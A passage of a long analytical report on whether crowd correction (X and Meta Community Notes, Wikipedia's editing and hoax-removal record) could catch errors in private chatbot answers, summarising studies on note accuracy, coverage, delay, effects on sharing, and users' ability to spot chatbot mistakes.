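Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint number is enough to describe each rater and note. They fitted the basic model with two viewpoint numbers to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. They then withheld some ratings from a smaller, later release of the data and tried to predict them. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.309 with one viewpoint number to 0.290 with two, and a third made almost no difference.

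The main axis of disagreement looks like left against right. The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. To test whether it only reflected those topics, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine notes. Adding the second axis reduced the error by more than the first had. So people seem to differ in a second way that carries over from topic to topic. It is less certain that this difference is trust in institutions, since nobody asked the raters about it, and some of it may reflect region or language.

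Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the trust axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it.

A model with two axes wouldn't get the missing notes shown. Their $i_n$ is low in both versions, so X's current rule would exclude them either way, and some of them may simply be less helpful. The second axis would help explain the low score, because the one-axis model can't distinguish a note that people at one end of the trust axis find helpful from a note that has little appeal to anyone. X would need a new rule to use that information. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present system, and accepting agreement across either one would be looser.

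There is also a statistical argument for keeping one axis. Goyal and colleagues note that a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra viewpoint numbers may absorb noise instead of real differences. They add that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress votes. The tests on withheld ratings largely answer this objection for X, which has an enormous amount of data. The objection would carry more weight for a new system for chatbot answers, which would start with very little data.

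### Why one private answer is not enough

Suppose a chatbot user gives an answer a thumbs-up, and μ is again 0.3. The model has to explain the remaining 0.7:

$$0.7 = i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

A user might give an answer a thumbs-up because they are generous, because the answer is good, or because it suits their opinions. The rating gives one equation with four unknown numbers, so it can't show which explanation is right. The penalties would still produce a result. With X's values, the model would assign 0.20 to leniency, 0.20 to the quality of the answer and 0.27 to viewpoint, leaving a small error. But it would produce the same split for every such thumbs-up, whether the answer was true or false.

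A user who likes 90% of their answers may be easily pleased or may be getting good answers. If nobody else sees those answers, more ratings from the same user can't show which is true, because adding 0.1 to the user's leniency and subtracting 0.1 from the score of every answer they have rated leaves all the predictions the same. Only other people's ratings of the same answers can separate the user's leniency from the quality of the answers.

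A company might already know a user's leniency and viewpoint from ratings of public material, but that user's rating of an AI answer would still give only one equation for two unknowns, the answer's quality and its viewpoint. Solving for both would take at least two raters with different viewpoints. Real ratings are noisy, so X requires at least five per note, and the median note in the data that Andreou and Sirivianos used had 37. Meta has no fixed number. According to *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the number depends on who rates the note and on how many people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta doesn't allow notes on private posts or messages.

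The ratings have to overlap across the system as well. If one group of people rated only medical answers, another rated only political ones, and nobody rated both, the model could find two camps within each group. But it couldn't match the medical camps to the political ones, because which camp gets a plus sign and which gets a minus is arbitrary in each group. Bridging therefore needs several ratings of each claim by people from different camps, and those people must be linked by other items they rated in common, directly or through a chain of other raters.

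Much of this overlap occurs naturally because posts are public. During the pilot, contributors made most of their ratings on tweets they came across in ordinary use. X also directs them to particular notes in a separate timeline, taking into account how recent the post is, how many likes and reposts it will probably get, and whether the note may be close to the threshold.

Even on X, some notes get too few ratings. Notes in Greek script get a median of 19 ratings, about half the overall median. X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the published share of Greek notes rose to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters seems to account for the gap.

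Better statistics can reduce how many ratings a note needs. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, closely track the estimated quality of notes. In their tests on heavily rated notes, this matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. A claim that needed 20 ratings might then need 12 to 15. That would save a considerable amount on a paid panel, but it wouldn't help when the only rating is one user's thumbs-up. An AI company could also reuse a note that a crowd had already approved for the same claim instead of convening a panel.

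## How well has Community Notes worked?

A note can help only if it is accurate, X displays it while people are still reading the post, and it changes what they believe or share. The notes X displays seem mostly accurate, and they reduce sharing considerably. But X displays only about one note in ten, and a misleading post has usually had most of its views by the time a note appears.

### Accuracy

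Medical professionals checked 205 Community Notes about COVID-19 and judged 97% of them accurate, according to a 2024 review by Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA (cited in Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*). If the notes were a random sample, the figure for all such notes would probably be between 94% and 99%.

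Displayed notes are a favourable sample, though, because bridging has filtered out most notes that the two camps disagree on. Vaccines are also an easier subject than breaking news, because journals and health agencies have already published much of the evidence a volunteer needs. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show how accurate notes are about a war or an election.

X also withholds many correct notes. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites a report on election misinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In that report, users never saw the notes on 74% of the misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate ones. The figure may not hold for other subjects.

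### How many notes people see

Of the notes that contributors wrote between January 2024 and June 2026, 9.4% had Helpful status and 87.1% still needed more ratings, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. The Helpful share has been falling since May 2024. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% had reached Helpful or Not Helpful status.

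These percentages make the system look somewhat worse than it is, because contributors also write notes arguing that a post needs no note, and X never displays those. Someone had made that argument, in a note or a rating, on about two thirds of the posts in Razuvayevskaya's data. Counting posts instead of notes gives a slightly better result. In data from November 2022 to July 2024, about 15% of the posts with a proposed note had one on display at some point. But neither method counts misleading posts that no contributor wrote about.

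Coverage also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo's *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) examined 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. X displayed 7.8% of English notes, 5.8% of Polish ones and 24.3% of Serbian ones. It displayed none in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes. India is among the countries with the most posts on X, but contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages.

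Some notes also disappear after going up. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. Of every 100 notes contributors wrote, about ten appeared and seven stayed up. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers.

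Notes seem to disappear partly because of how people rate them once they are displayed. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note appeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more favourable, while those with opposing records became less so, and the split was widest for notes that later disappeared. The researchers conclude that polarised rating removes notes more often than poor quality does. To test this, they reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposing raters submitted after display, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. But leaving out the people most likely to disapprove would raise the score of almost any note, and the researchers did not check whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. Their finding that opposing raters turned against notes citing high-quality websites is better evidence that X is losing good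 notes.

### Delay

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that a post got its first Helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days. Once written, a note typically took 6.2 hours to reach Helpful status, so much of the delay came before the note was written. Notes written later were also less likely to reach Helpful status.

Posts spread much faster than notes appear. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that posts that eventually received a note had, after about six hours, half the reposts they would have at 36 hours. The median note appeared after 18.1 hours.

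### Effect on readers and on spread

The main evidence on belief comes from Twitter's surveys, in which notes made people less likely to agree with a misleading claim. The company also ran an experiment in which people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts than a control group who could not. The experiment measured individual decisions and doesn't show how far a post would have travelled without a note, because each person who decides against reposting also keeps the post from their followers.

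Two teams outside the company estimated how notes affect a post's spread by comparing posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Chuai and Pilarski's team did one study, and Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues did the other, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025).

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
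| Posts | 6,757 with a displayed note and 33,321 whose proposed notes never qualified | 40,968, matched one to one |
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Comparison | A weighted average of posts without a displayed note | One post with a similar author and content but no displayed note |
| Time measured after display | 48 hours | 1 to 12 hours |
| Reduction in further reposts | 46.1% | 62.0% |

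Slaughter's team used a method called synthetic control. For each post with a note, they combined several posts without one, weighting them so that the combination matched the noted post's history of views, replies, likes and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards. As a check, they pretended that every note had appeared an hour early and found no effect during that hour.

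Chuai and Pilarski's team used difference-in-differences. They measured how much reposting changed after a note appeared and subtracted the change for the matched post over the same hours. This method assumes that, without the note, reposts of the two posts would have kept changing in parallel, as they had in the hours before it appeared.

Both methods could overstate the effect of notes when a news report debunks a post, because the report may lead raters to approve the note and other users to stop sharing the post. Still, two teams using different methods found a large drop in reposts, and their estimates probably differ partly because of the periods they studied. Chuai and Pilarski's team found that notes cut further reposts by about 25% in the first two months of their data and by 70.5% after 21 months. The posts Slaughter's team studied all came from the earlier part of that period.

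Over a post's whole life, the effect is much smaller. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduced reposts by 11.6%, likes by 13.3% and views by 5.5%. Their figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts and nearly 60% of the views came before the note appeared. Faster notes could roughly double the reduction in reposts without being more persuasive. If notes had appeared while half of the reposts were still to come, and had reduced those by the same 46%, total reposts would have fallen by about 23%.

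Notes also push some authors to delete their posts. In Chuai and Pilarski's data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of those without, and the researchers estimate that a note roughly doubles the odds of deletion. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) suggests that authors don't lose followers when their posts receive notes.

### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

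Few notes link directly to professional fact-checkers. Stewart and her co-authors found that 3.2% of notes linked to any of 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. They cite earlier research by Borenstein and colleagues (2025), who put the share at at least 5% of English notes and 7% of those displayed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite the same research for a figure of about 33%, which presumably comes from a broader count.

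X displayed 12.7% of notes that linked to a fact-checker, compared with 8.1% of other notes. The difference was largest in Japanese, where notes citing a fact-checker were displayed about twice as often as Japanese notes in general. In Italian they were displayed slightly less often than average, even though Italian contributors cited fact-checkers more than any other large language group did. The links may persuade raters, but fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easy to settle, in which case notes on those claims would do well even without the links.

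Counting links to fact-checkers probably understates how much Community Notes depends on them. Contributors also cite news media and Wikipedia, which may have relied on a fact-checker's work, and a contributor who has read a fact check can cite the original document instead of the fact check.

Platforms that adopt notes may stop paying fact-checkers. In 2024, Meta and grants were the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations. After Meta announced the end of its US programme, 30% of organisations in a survey by the network expected to publish less, and 8% thought they might close. If that happened, contributors would have fewer fact checks to cite, especially in languages with only one fact-checking organisation.

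### Contributors who leave

Since 2024, about 40,000 people a month have written at least one note on X, and about 605,000 a month have written or rated one. The number of writers has held steady because newcomers have replaced those who left, but newcomers are leaving sooner. Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

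Community Notes also depends on a small group of prolific writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 1% of writers had produced 36% of all Helpful notes since 2024, so losing a few hundred of them could matter more than losing thousands of casual users. By 2026 a handful of AI note writers were producing most of the notes that reached Helpful status, and human contributions were far below their peak.

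To test whether contributors give up when their notes aren't displayed, the researchers compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold of 0.40 with newcomers whose first note scored just below it. The two groups should differ mainly by luck. About 69% of those just below the threshold wrote a second note. Having the first note displayed raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so display may have made no difference. In May 2025, when a fault briefly hid all notes on X, the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Many people kept writing and rating notes that the public couldn't see, although some may not have known about the fault.

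Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. The same paper cites Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that Community Notes activity fell when X introduced Grok. A good answer from Grok helps the person who asked, but it doesn't add a note to the post for later readers.

### Meta's version

Meta stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States on 7 April 2025 and began displaying notes the same day, as it announced in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). By September 2025 about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, but Meta had published only 6% of them, or roughly 900, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. A year later Meta reported 1.4 million contributors, and it now publishes about 240 notes a day.

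Meta says it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the US fact-checking programme, but the notes are on different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% for X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

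AFP does not choose falsehoods to check at random, and a crowd may reasonably worry about other things. But professionals had already published the evidence on each of these posts, so writing a note should have been comparatively easy. If contributors missed 97% of them, the larger daily total is not a good reason to think that notes can replace fact-checkers.

Meta nevertheless intends community notes to replace fact-checkers. On 9 September 2026 it began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, leaving out Brazil, its largest market in the region. People in the test countries can sign up to write and rate notes, but the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that the public won't see any notes during the test and that fact-checking will continue. Meta plans to publish notes and move away from fact-checkers once it is confident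 that notes work well, but it has set no date.

The Oversight Board objected the next day, urging Meta not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for fact-checking" and pointing out that notes often rely on fact-checkers, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In March, the Board had advised Meta to keep notes out of countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or ongoing crises, at least until Meta could show that its safeguards worked. Meta replied in June in *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the recommendation "in part" and consider the Board's criteria. The International Fact-Checking Network says that several of the 16 countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, are the kind the Board warned about.

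Meta replied to the September criticism that there were "no changes to our third-party fact checking program at this time", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. This is consistent with the plan but doesn't address the objection, which is about what happens after the test.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter. The network's members have money at stake, since about three quarters have received funding from Meta. The Board based its doubts mainly on research about X, because Meta had given it only a few summary figures, in confidence. Meta promised to release data comparable to X's, but so far publishes only a daily selection of about 40 notes.

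Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November 2026 US midterms, after finding that Meta's web page for selected notes also exposed what appeared to be the full daily list. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), he reports that about a quarter were about US politics. An AI model sorted the notes, and he agreed with it on 90% of those he checked himself. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many added unnecessary context or an opinion instead of checking a fact. Raters had called all of these notes helpful, so Meta's count of published notes includes many that don't correct a falsehood.

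### What carries over to private answers

Community Notes works best on widely seen posts. The posts with notes in Slaughter's study averaged 2.7 million views. Attention falls quickly for posts with fewer views, as requests for notes show. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 5.9 million requests on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of the posts got the five requests needed to alert X's best writers. The other 2.3 million fell short even though they were public. A private answer could get five requests only if the AI company combined requests about the same claim from different conversations.

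Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads the answer at once, so a note could reach that person only as a later message. For other people, the delay matters less if the question keeps coming up. A note that took 15 hours would miss many of the people asking about that morning's plane accident, but hardly any of those who will ask about a common drug interaction over the next year. The large reductions in reposting have no equivalent in a private chat. A note there needs to change the reader's mind, and there is less evidence about whether notes do that.

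Volunteers would also find fewer sources to cite when checking private AI conversations. A note on a viral photo can link to a news report or a fact check, but nobody has published a fact check of what a chatbot told a tenant about their lease. Notes could most plausibly match the accuracy found in the COVID review when they address claims about public facts and the sources are publicly available.

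Volunteers can also do only so much. Based on totals since 2024, X has displayed about 200 notes a day worldwide, close to Meta's 240. If a chatbot company had equally productive volunteers and used each note in only one conversation, it would help about 200 people a day. To help more, it would have to reserve notes for claims that recur.

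## What does Wikipedia's record of correcting errors show?

On Wikipedia, anyone who spots a false sentence can usually remove it without a vote, and the next person to open the page sees the corrected text. Community Notes, by contrast, leaves a false post unchanged and adds a comment underneath. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo obvious damage within minutes, but plausible errors can last for years.

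### From an edit to a correction

All readers of a Wikipedia article see the same current version. Anyone with a web browser can edit most pages, even without an account, and edits go live immediately, according to *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper on testing language models. The software keeps every earlier version in a public history, with the time and author of each change. Anyone who objects to an edit can revert it, which restores the earlier text. In January 2024, people made around 7 million edits and reverted 300,000 of them, or about 4%.

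Many editors keep watchlists, which show recent changes to pages they have chosen to follow. Patrollers go through new edits and articles across the site, and *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) calls the work of these and other volunteers the main defence against disinformation. Wikipedia also has bots, such as ClueBot NG, which tries to detect and revert vandalism automatically, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*.

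Editors who disagree about a change can debate it on the article's public talk page. Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source, so an editor who doubts an unsourced claim can delete it or mark it "citation needed" without proving it false. Avieson, in *Editors, sources and the go back button*, credits Wikipedia's editorial structure with keeping out false health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were struggling to contain it.

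Wikipedia mostly publishes edits first and checks them afterwards. In 2008, the German edition introduced Flagged Revisions, which holds back edits by new users until an experienced editor approves them. Some people wanted it on many more of the Wikimedia Foundation's sites, but this mostly didn't happen, according to the research review *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions* (Bayer and Clayoquot, 2025).

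Counting reverts is a poor way to measure how well Wikipedia corrects errors. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined newcomers' edits over 14-day periods and found 16,381 article edits that someone later reverted. About three quarters of the reverts came within 48 hours, but 11% of those fast reverts were newcomers undoing their own edits, often small mistakes or tests. Editors also revert jokes, broken formatting and sometimes good changes. A better test starts with claims known to be false.

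### Planted errors

Alexander Halavais, a professor, added subtle falsehoods to Wikipedia, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected the obscure ones to last, but volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). However, editors can look up everything a person has changed, so finding one of his false edits could have led them to the rest.

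For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus inserted 36 false claims, mostly into articles about philosophers, and tried to make his edits harder to trace. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 claims, marked three as needing a source and left 18 unchanged (raw data in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*). Their median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that on less prominent articles, according to Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*. Despite Magnus's precautions, two editors each removed three claims that he had entered in a row, so an isolated false claim would probably have had less than an even chance of being caught.

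A claim that a wild dog had mauled Kierkegaard as a boy lasted two minutes. But claims that Kant's friends admired his poetry and that Bertrand Russell had published poems under a pseudonym stayed up for the full 48 hours, even though both philosophers are very famous. Magnus also wrote that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol. Nearly 52 hours later, a vandal turned a few sentences of the Hume article into sexually explicit nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism immediately, and only then noticed the wrestling claim and marked it "citation needed".

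Magnus repeated the study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got "surprisingly similar results". The original included only 36 claims, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. But there is no sign that 15 years of new tools and rules transformed how Wikipedia handles this kind of error.

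### What the bots contribute

ClueBot NG, a Wikipedia anti-vandalism bot, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treats these breakdowns as a natural experiment. While the bot was offline, edits took almost twice as long to revert and a smaller share of them was reverted, but other editors and tools eventually dealt with the edits the bot would have caught.

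The breakdowns were probably unrelated to the amount of vandalism, so this is fairly good evidence that the bot sped up correction. It also shows that Wikipedia has some redundancy. The backup worked because the damage stayed on a public page, where somebody could still find it weeks later.

### Hoaxes that survive

In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 articles about invented people, places and events that editors had eventually identified as hoaxes. Patrollers looked at 80% of all new articles within an hour of their creation and 95% within a day. Of the hoaxes, 90% were flagged within an hour of that first check and 92% within a day, but 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that got through its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

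Editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of someone flagging them and 99% within a month. For the hoaxes that lasted, nearly all the delay therefore came before anyone had noticed the problem. True survival times are also longer than the measured ones, because the data leave out hoaxes that nobody had found. When the researchers ran detection software over Wikipedia's history, they found an article on a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, "Steve Moertel", that had been there for almost seven years.

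One might expect survival to depend mainly on traffic. If each reader has the same small chance *p* of spotting a hoax and reporting it, and the page gets *v* views a day, then

$$\text{average readers before someone reports it} = \frac{1}{p} \qquad \text{average days} = \frac{1}{pv}$$

If *p* is one in a thousand, a hoax with 1,000 views a day would last about a day. One with three views a day, the median among hoaxes that survived at least a week, would last about 11 months. Each would mislead about a thousand people.

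Traffic explains only part of the difference. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Long-lived hoaxes also collected more views in total, which Kumar and colleagues take as evidence against a constant chance per view. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a hoax that survives by luck also has more time to collect views. Their experiment is more convincing. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with genuine articles and asked people to pick out the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for "Mama Mo Yeah" and only 33% for "TV5 (Malaysia)". So *p* varies widely between hoaxes.

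A plausible error can last for years on a Wikipedia page with many readers, as a false account of a Nazi camp in Warsaw did. For most of 15 years, the English article said that the camp had gas chambers and that 200,000 people had died there. The claims spread to other articles and a dozen other languages, and were viewed more than 500,000 times in English, according to the European Jewish Congress' *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*. That is roughly 90 views a day, about 30 times the median for hoaxes that lasted at least a week. Readers who came to learn about the camp were unlikely to know that the account was wrong.

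Attention can also attract falsehoods. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) found that people tend to create hoaxes about a topic after a surge of interest in it.

### Errors that appear without an edit

Watchlists and patrols show Wikipedia editors what has changed on a page, but they don't help when the page stays the same and its evidence is discredited. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), Haohan Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had added just over half of these before the retraction, and the median time until someone removed the citation or warned readers was 3.68 years.

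The delay in correcting citations to retracted papers varied widely by field. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences. Corrections came sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation, and later when other researchers had cited the paper often. Retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million papers Wikipedia cites, and a sentence may be true even if its source has been retracted. But the delay is a warning about chatbots, because their answers can also become outdated without anyone changing them.

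### How many errors remain

The best-known comparison of Wikipedia with a professional encyclopaedia is Giles (2005), *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a news article in Nature. The journal sent scholars 50 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, and 42 pairs produced usable reviews. In those 42 pairs, the scholars found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (3.9 per article) and 123 in Britannica (2.9 per article). They found four serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, in each encyclopaedia. Wikipedia's articles were longer on average, so the gap per word is smaller. Britannica called for a retraction, but Nature (2006) rejected its criticisms.

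Between 2008 and 2012, other researchers compared Wikipedia's articles on subjects such as oncology, pharmaceuticals and psychiatry with professional sources and generally rated their depth and coverage highly. These reviews mostly cover science and medicine, where good sources are plentiful. They also measure how accurate a page was on one day, so they can't show how long its errors had been there.

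Language models have made it possible to search Wikipedia much more widely for statements that contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built a system called CLAIRE to do this, described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They used it to check 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23, or 3.3% of the 700, contradicted something else on the site. The range of uncertainty is 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean tens of millions of such facts across the encyclopaedia.

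The 3.3% figure is the share of facts that contradict another fact, which differs from the share that are false. One of two contradictory statements may well be right, and a false statement that nothing else contradicts isn't counted. CLAIRE also misses some contradictions, so the researchers treat 3.3% as a minimum.

One article said that a French nobleman born in 1492 had received a title in 1515, while a table elsewhere dated the title to 1492. In a separate set of 331 contradictory facts from important, actively maintained articles, 55% involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one. Few readers would doubt a date that was off by a year, even if many saw it.

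In articles known to contain contradictions, eight experienced editors found 65% more of them per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or other tools of their choice. Semnani and colleagues also found that many contradictions editors had tagged in the past had since been resolved. As with the hoaxes, finding errors seems to be harder than fixing them.

### One page and many answers

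A single correction helps far fewer people in a private chatbot conversation than on Wikipedia. Suppose one reader in a thousand would recognise a particular false claim and act on it. On Wikipedia, about a thousand people would read the claim before someone removed it, and everyone after that would see the corrected page. If the same claim appeared in private chatbot answers, each correction would stay in one conversation, so in a million conversations about 999,000 users would miss the error.

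The company has no page to edit. Replacing one stored answer would leave all the differently worded answers unchanged, and changing what the model has learned is much less precise than deleting a sentence.

Letting a single editor change a Wikipedia article without approval is also safe only because other people can inspect the change and undo it if it is wrong or malicious. If a chatbot company let one user's correction alter other people's answers, nobody outside the company could inspect or undo that correction unless the company published a history of corrections.

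In August 2026, someone falsely recorded the death of OpenAI's chief executive on Wikipedia, and Google's automatically generated information panel showed the same claim, according to *The correction runs on a different clock*, a post on a personal blog. Wikipedia's edit history shows when the claim appeared and when an editor removed it. Google publishes no such record for its panel, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long it was wrong.

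Public history also helps people find errors. In the hoax experiment, Kumar and colleagues' software picked out the hoax 86% of the time, compared with 66% for human readers, who tended to trust long articles with plenty of links. The software could use the author's editing record and mentions of the subject in other articles. When it used only the articles' appearance, which the researchers had matched, it did no better than guessing. A chatbot answer has no author's editing record to check.

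In *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus cites a talk in which Jim Hendler said that Wikipedia became more acceptable partly because its community changed its culture and practices in response to criticism. Magnus observes that ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. A company can adopt rules for handling errors, but ChatGPT's users can't develop and enforce rules among themselves as Wikipedia's editors do.

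Wikipedia does no better than a chatbot at reaching people who have already read something false. It doesn't notify earlier readers when a page changes, and correcting the English article on the Warsaw camp doesn't automatically correct the translations.

Some chatbots also look up web pages before answering, and these can already draw on the same Wikipedia articles. If an editor fixes an article, a chatbot that reads the new version can give the right answer to everyone who asks, and the editor needs no access to their conversations. This is probably the simplest existing way for one person to correct many private answers. It works only for subjects that Wikipedia covers, and only if the chatbot reads the page and reports it faithfully. Chatbots that do so can also repeat any errors that remain in Wikipedia.

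### Is AI reducing Wikipedia's readers and editors?

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that people viewed 8% fewer pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Such counts are hard to get right because some bots imitate human visitors, and a spike in traffic from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from bots. Pew Research Center puts declared and detected bot traffic at more than 88 billion views in 2025, or about 240 million a day, compared with an average of 508 million human views a day over the past decade.

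The longer-term fall appears to be larger. Monthly visits dropped 23% between 2022 and 2025, according to the analytics company Similarweb. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites Similarweb's figures but doubts that AI summaries are the main reason, and points to a generational change in how people look for information.

Some studies try to separate AI's effect from other causes. A University of Washington paper estimated that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5% (reported in Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). Google disputes the measure. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles similar to what ChatGPT would write lost views relative to other articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025)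 found only a slight decline in some scientific categories during 2024 and did not establish the cause. AI has probably taken some of Wikipedia's readers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

There is much less evidence that Wikipedia is losing editors. The study of ChatGPT's launch found signs that similar articles, particularly new ones, were also getting fewer edits, but the result was inconclusive. Editors may respond more slowly than readers, so a drop in editing could still come. The foundation warns that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. This is plausible, because people have to read Wikipedia before they can notice a mistake in it. English Wikipedia has only about 40,000 editors who make at least five edits a month, according to *Reliability of Wikipedia*.

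AI can also give the remaining editors more to check. In interviews reported in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), Wikipedia editors and other experts said that AI writing tools might make editors more productive but might also spread misinformation. Wiki Education, which runs Wikipedia editing courses, used detection software on 3,078 new articles written in its programmes since 2022 and flagged 178 as likely to contain AI text. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), which summarises the findings, few of the flagged articles cited invented sources. More often, the source was real but did not support the sentence that cited it, which an editor can discover only by reading the source.

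## Do people notice and report errors in their own AI conversations?

A company can learn of an error from a private conversation only if the user notices it and then reports it, and people can fail at either step. A tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give may accept a wrong figure because they have nothing to compare it with. A programmer whose code won't run knows at once that something is wrong, but may ask again without pressing the thumbs-down button.

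### How often people catch errors

The most direct evidence on whether people notice errors comes from an experiment by Tiffany Li's team at Stevens Institute of Technology. The team built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a report button, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reporting problems. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

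Participants had a button for reporting errors, instructions to use it and a bonus, so most who noticed an error probably reported it. The 15% is therefore a better measure of how often people notice errors than of how often they would report them in everyday use. The errors also affected learning. Participants who encountered them got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* calls the design a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

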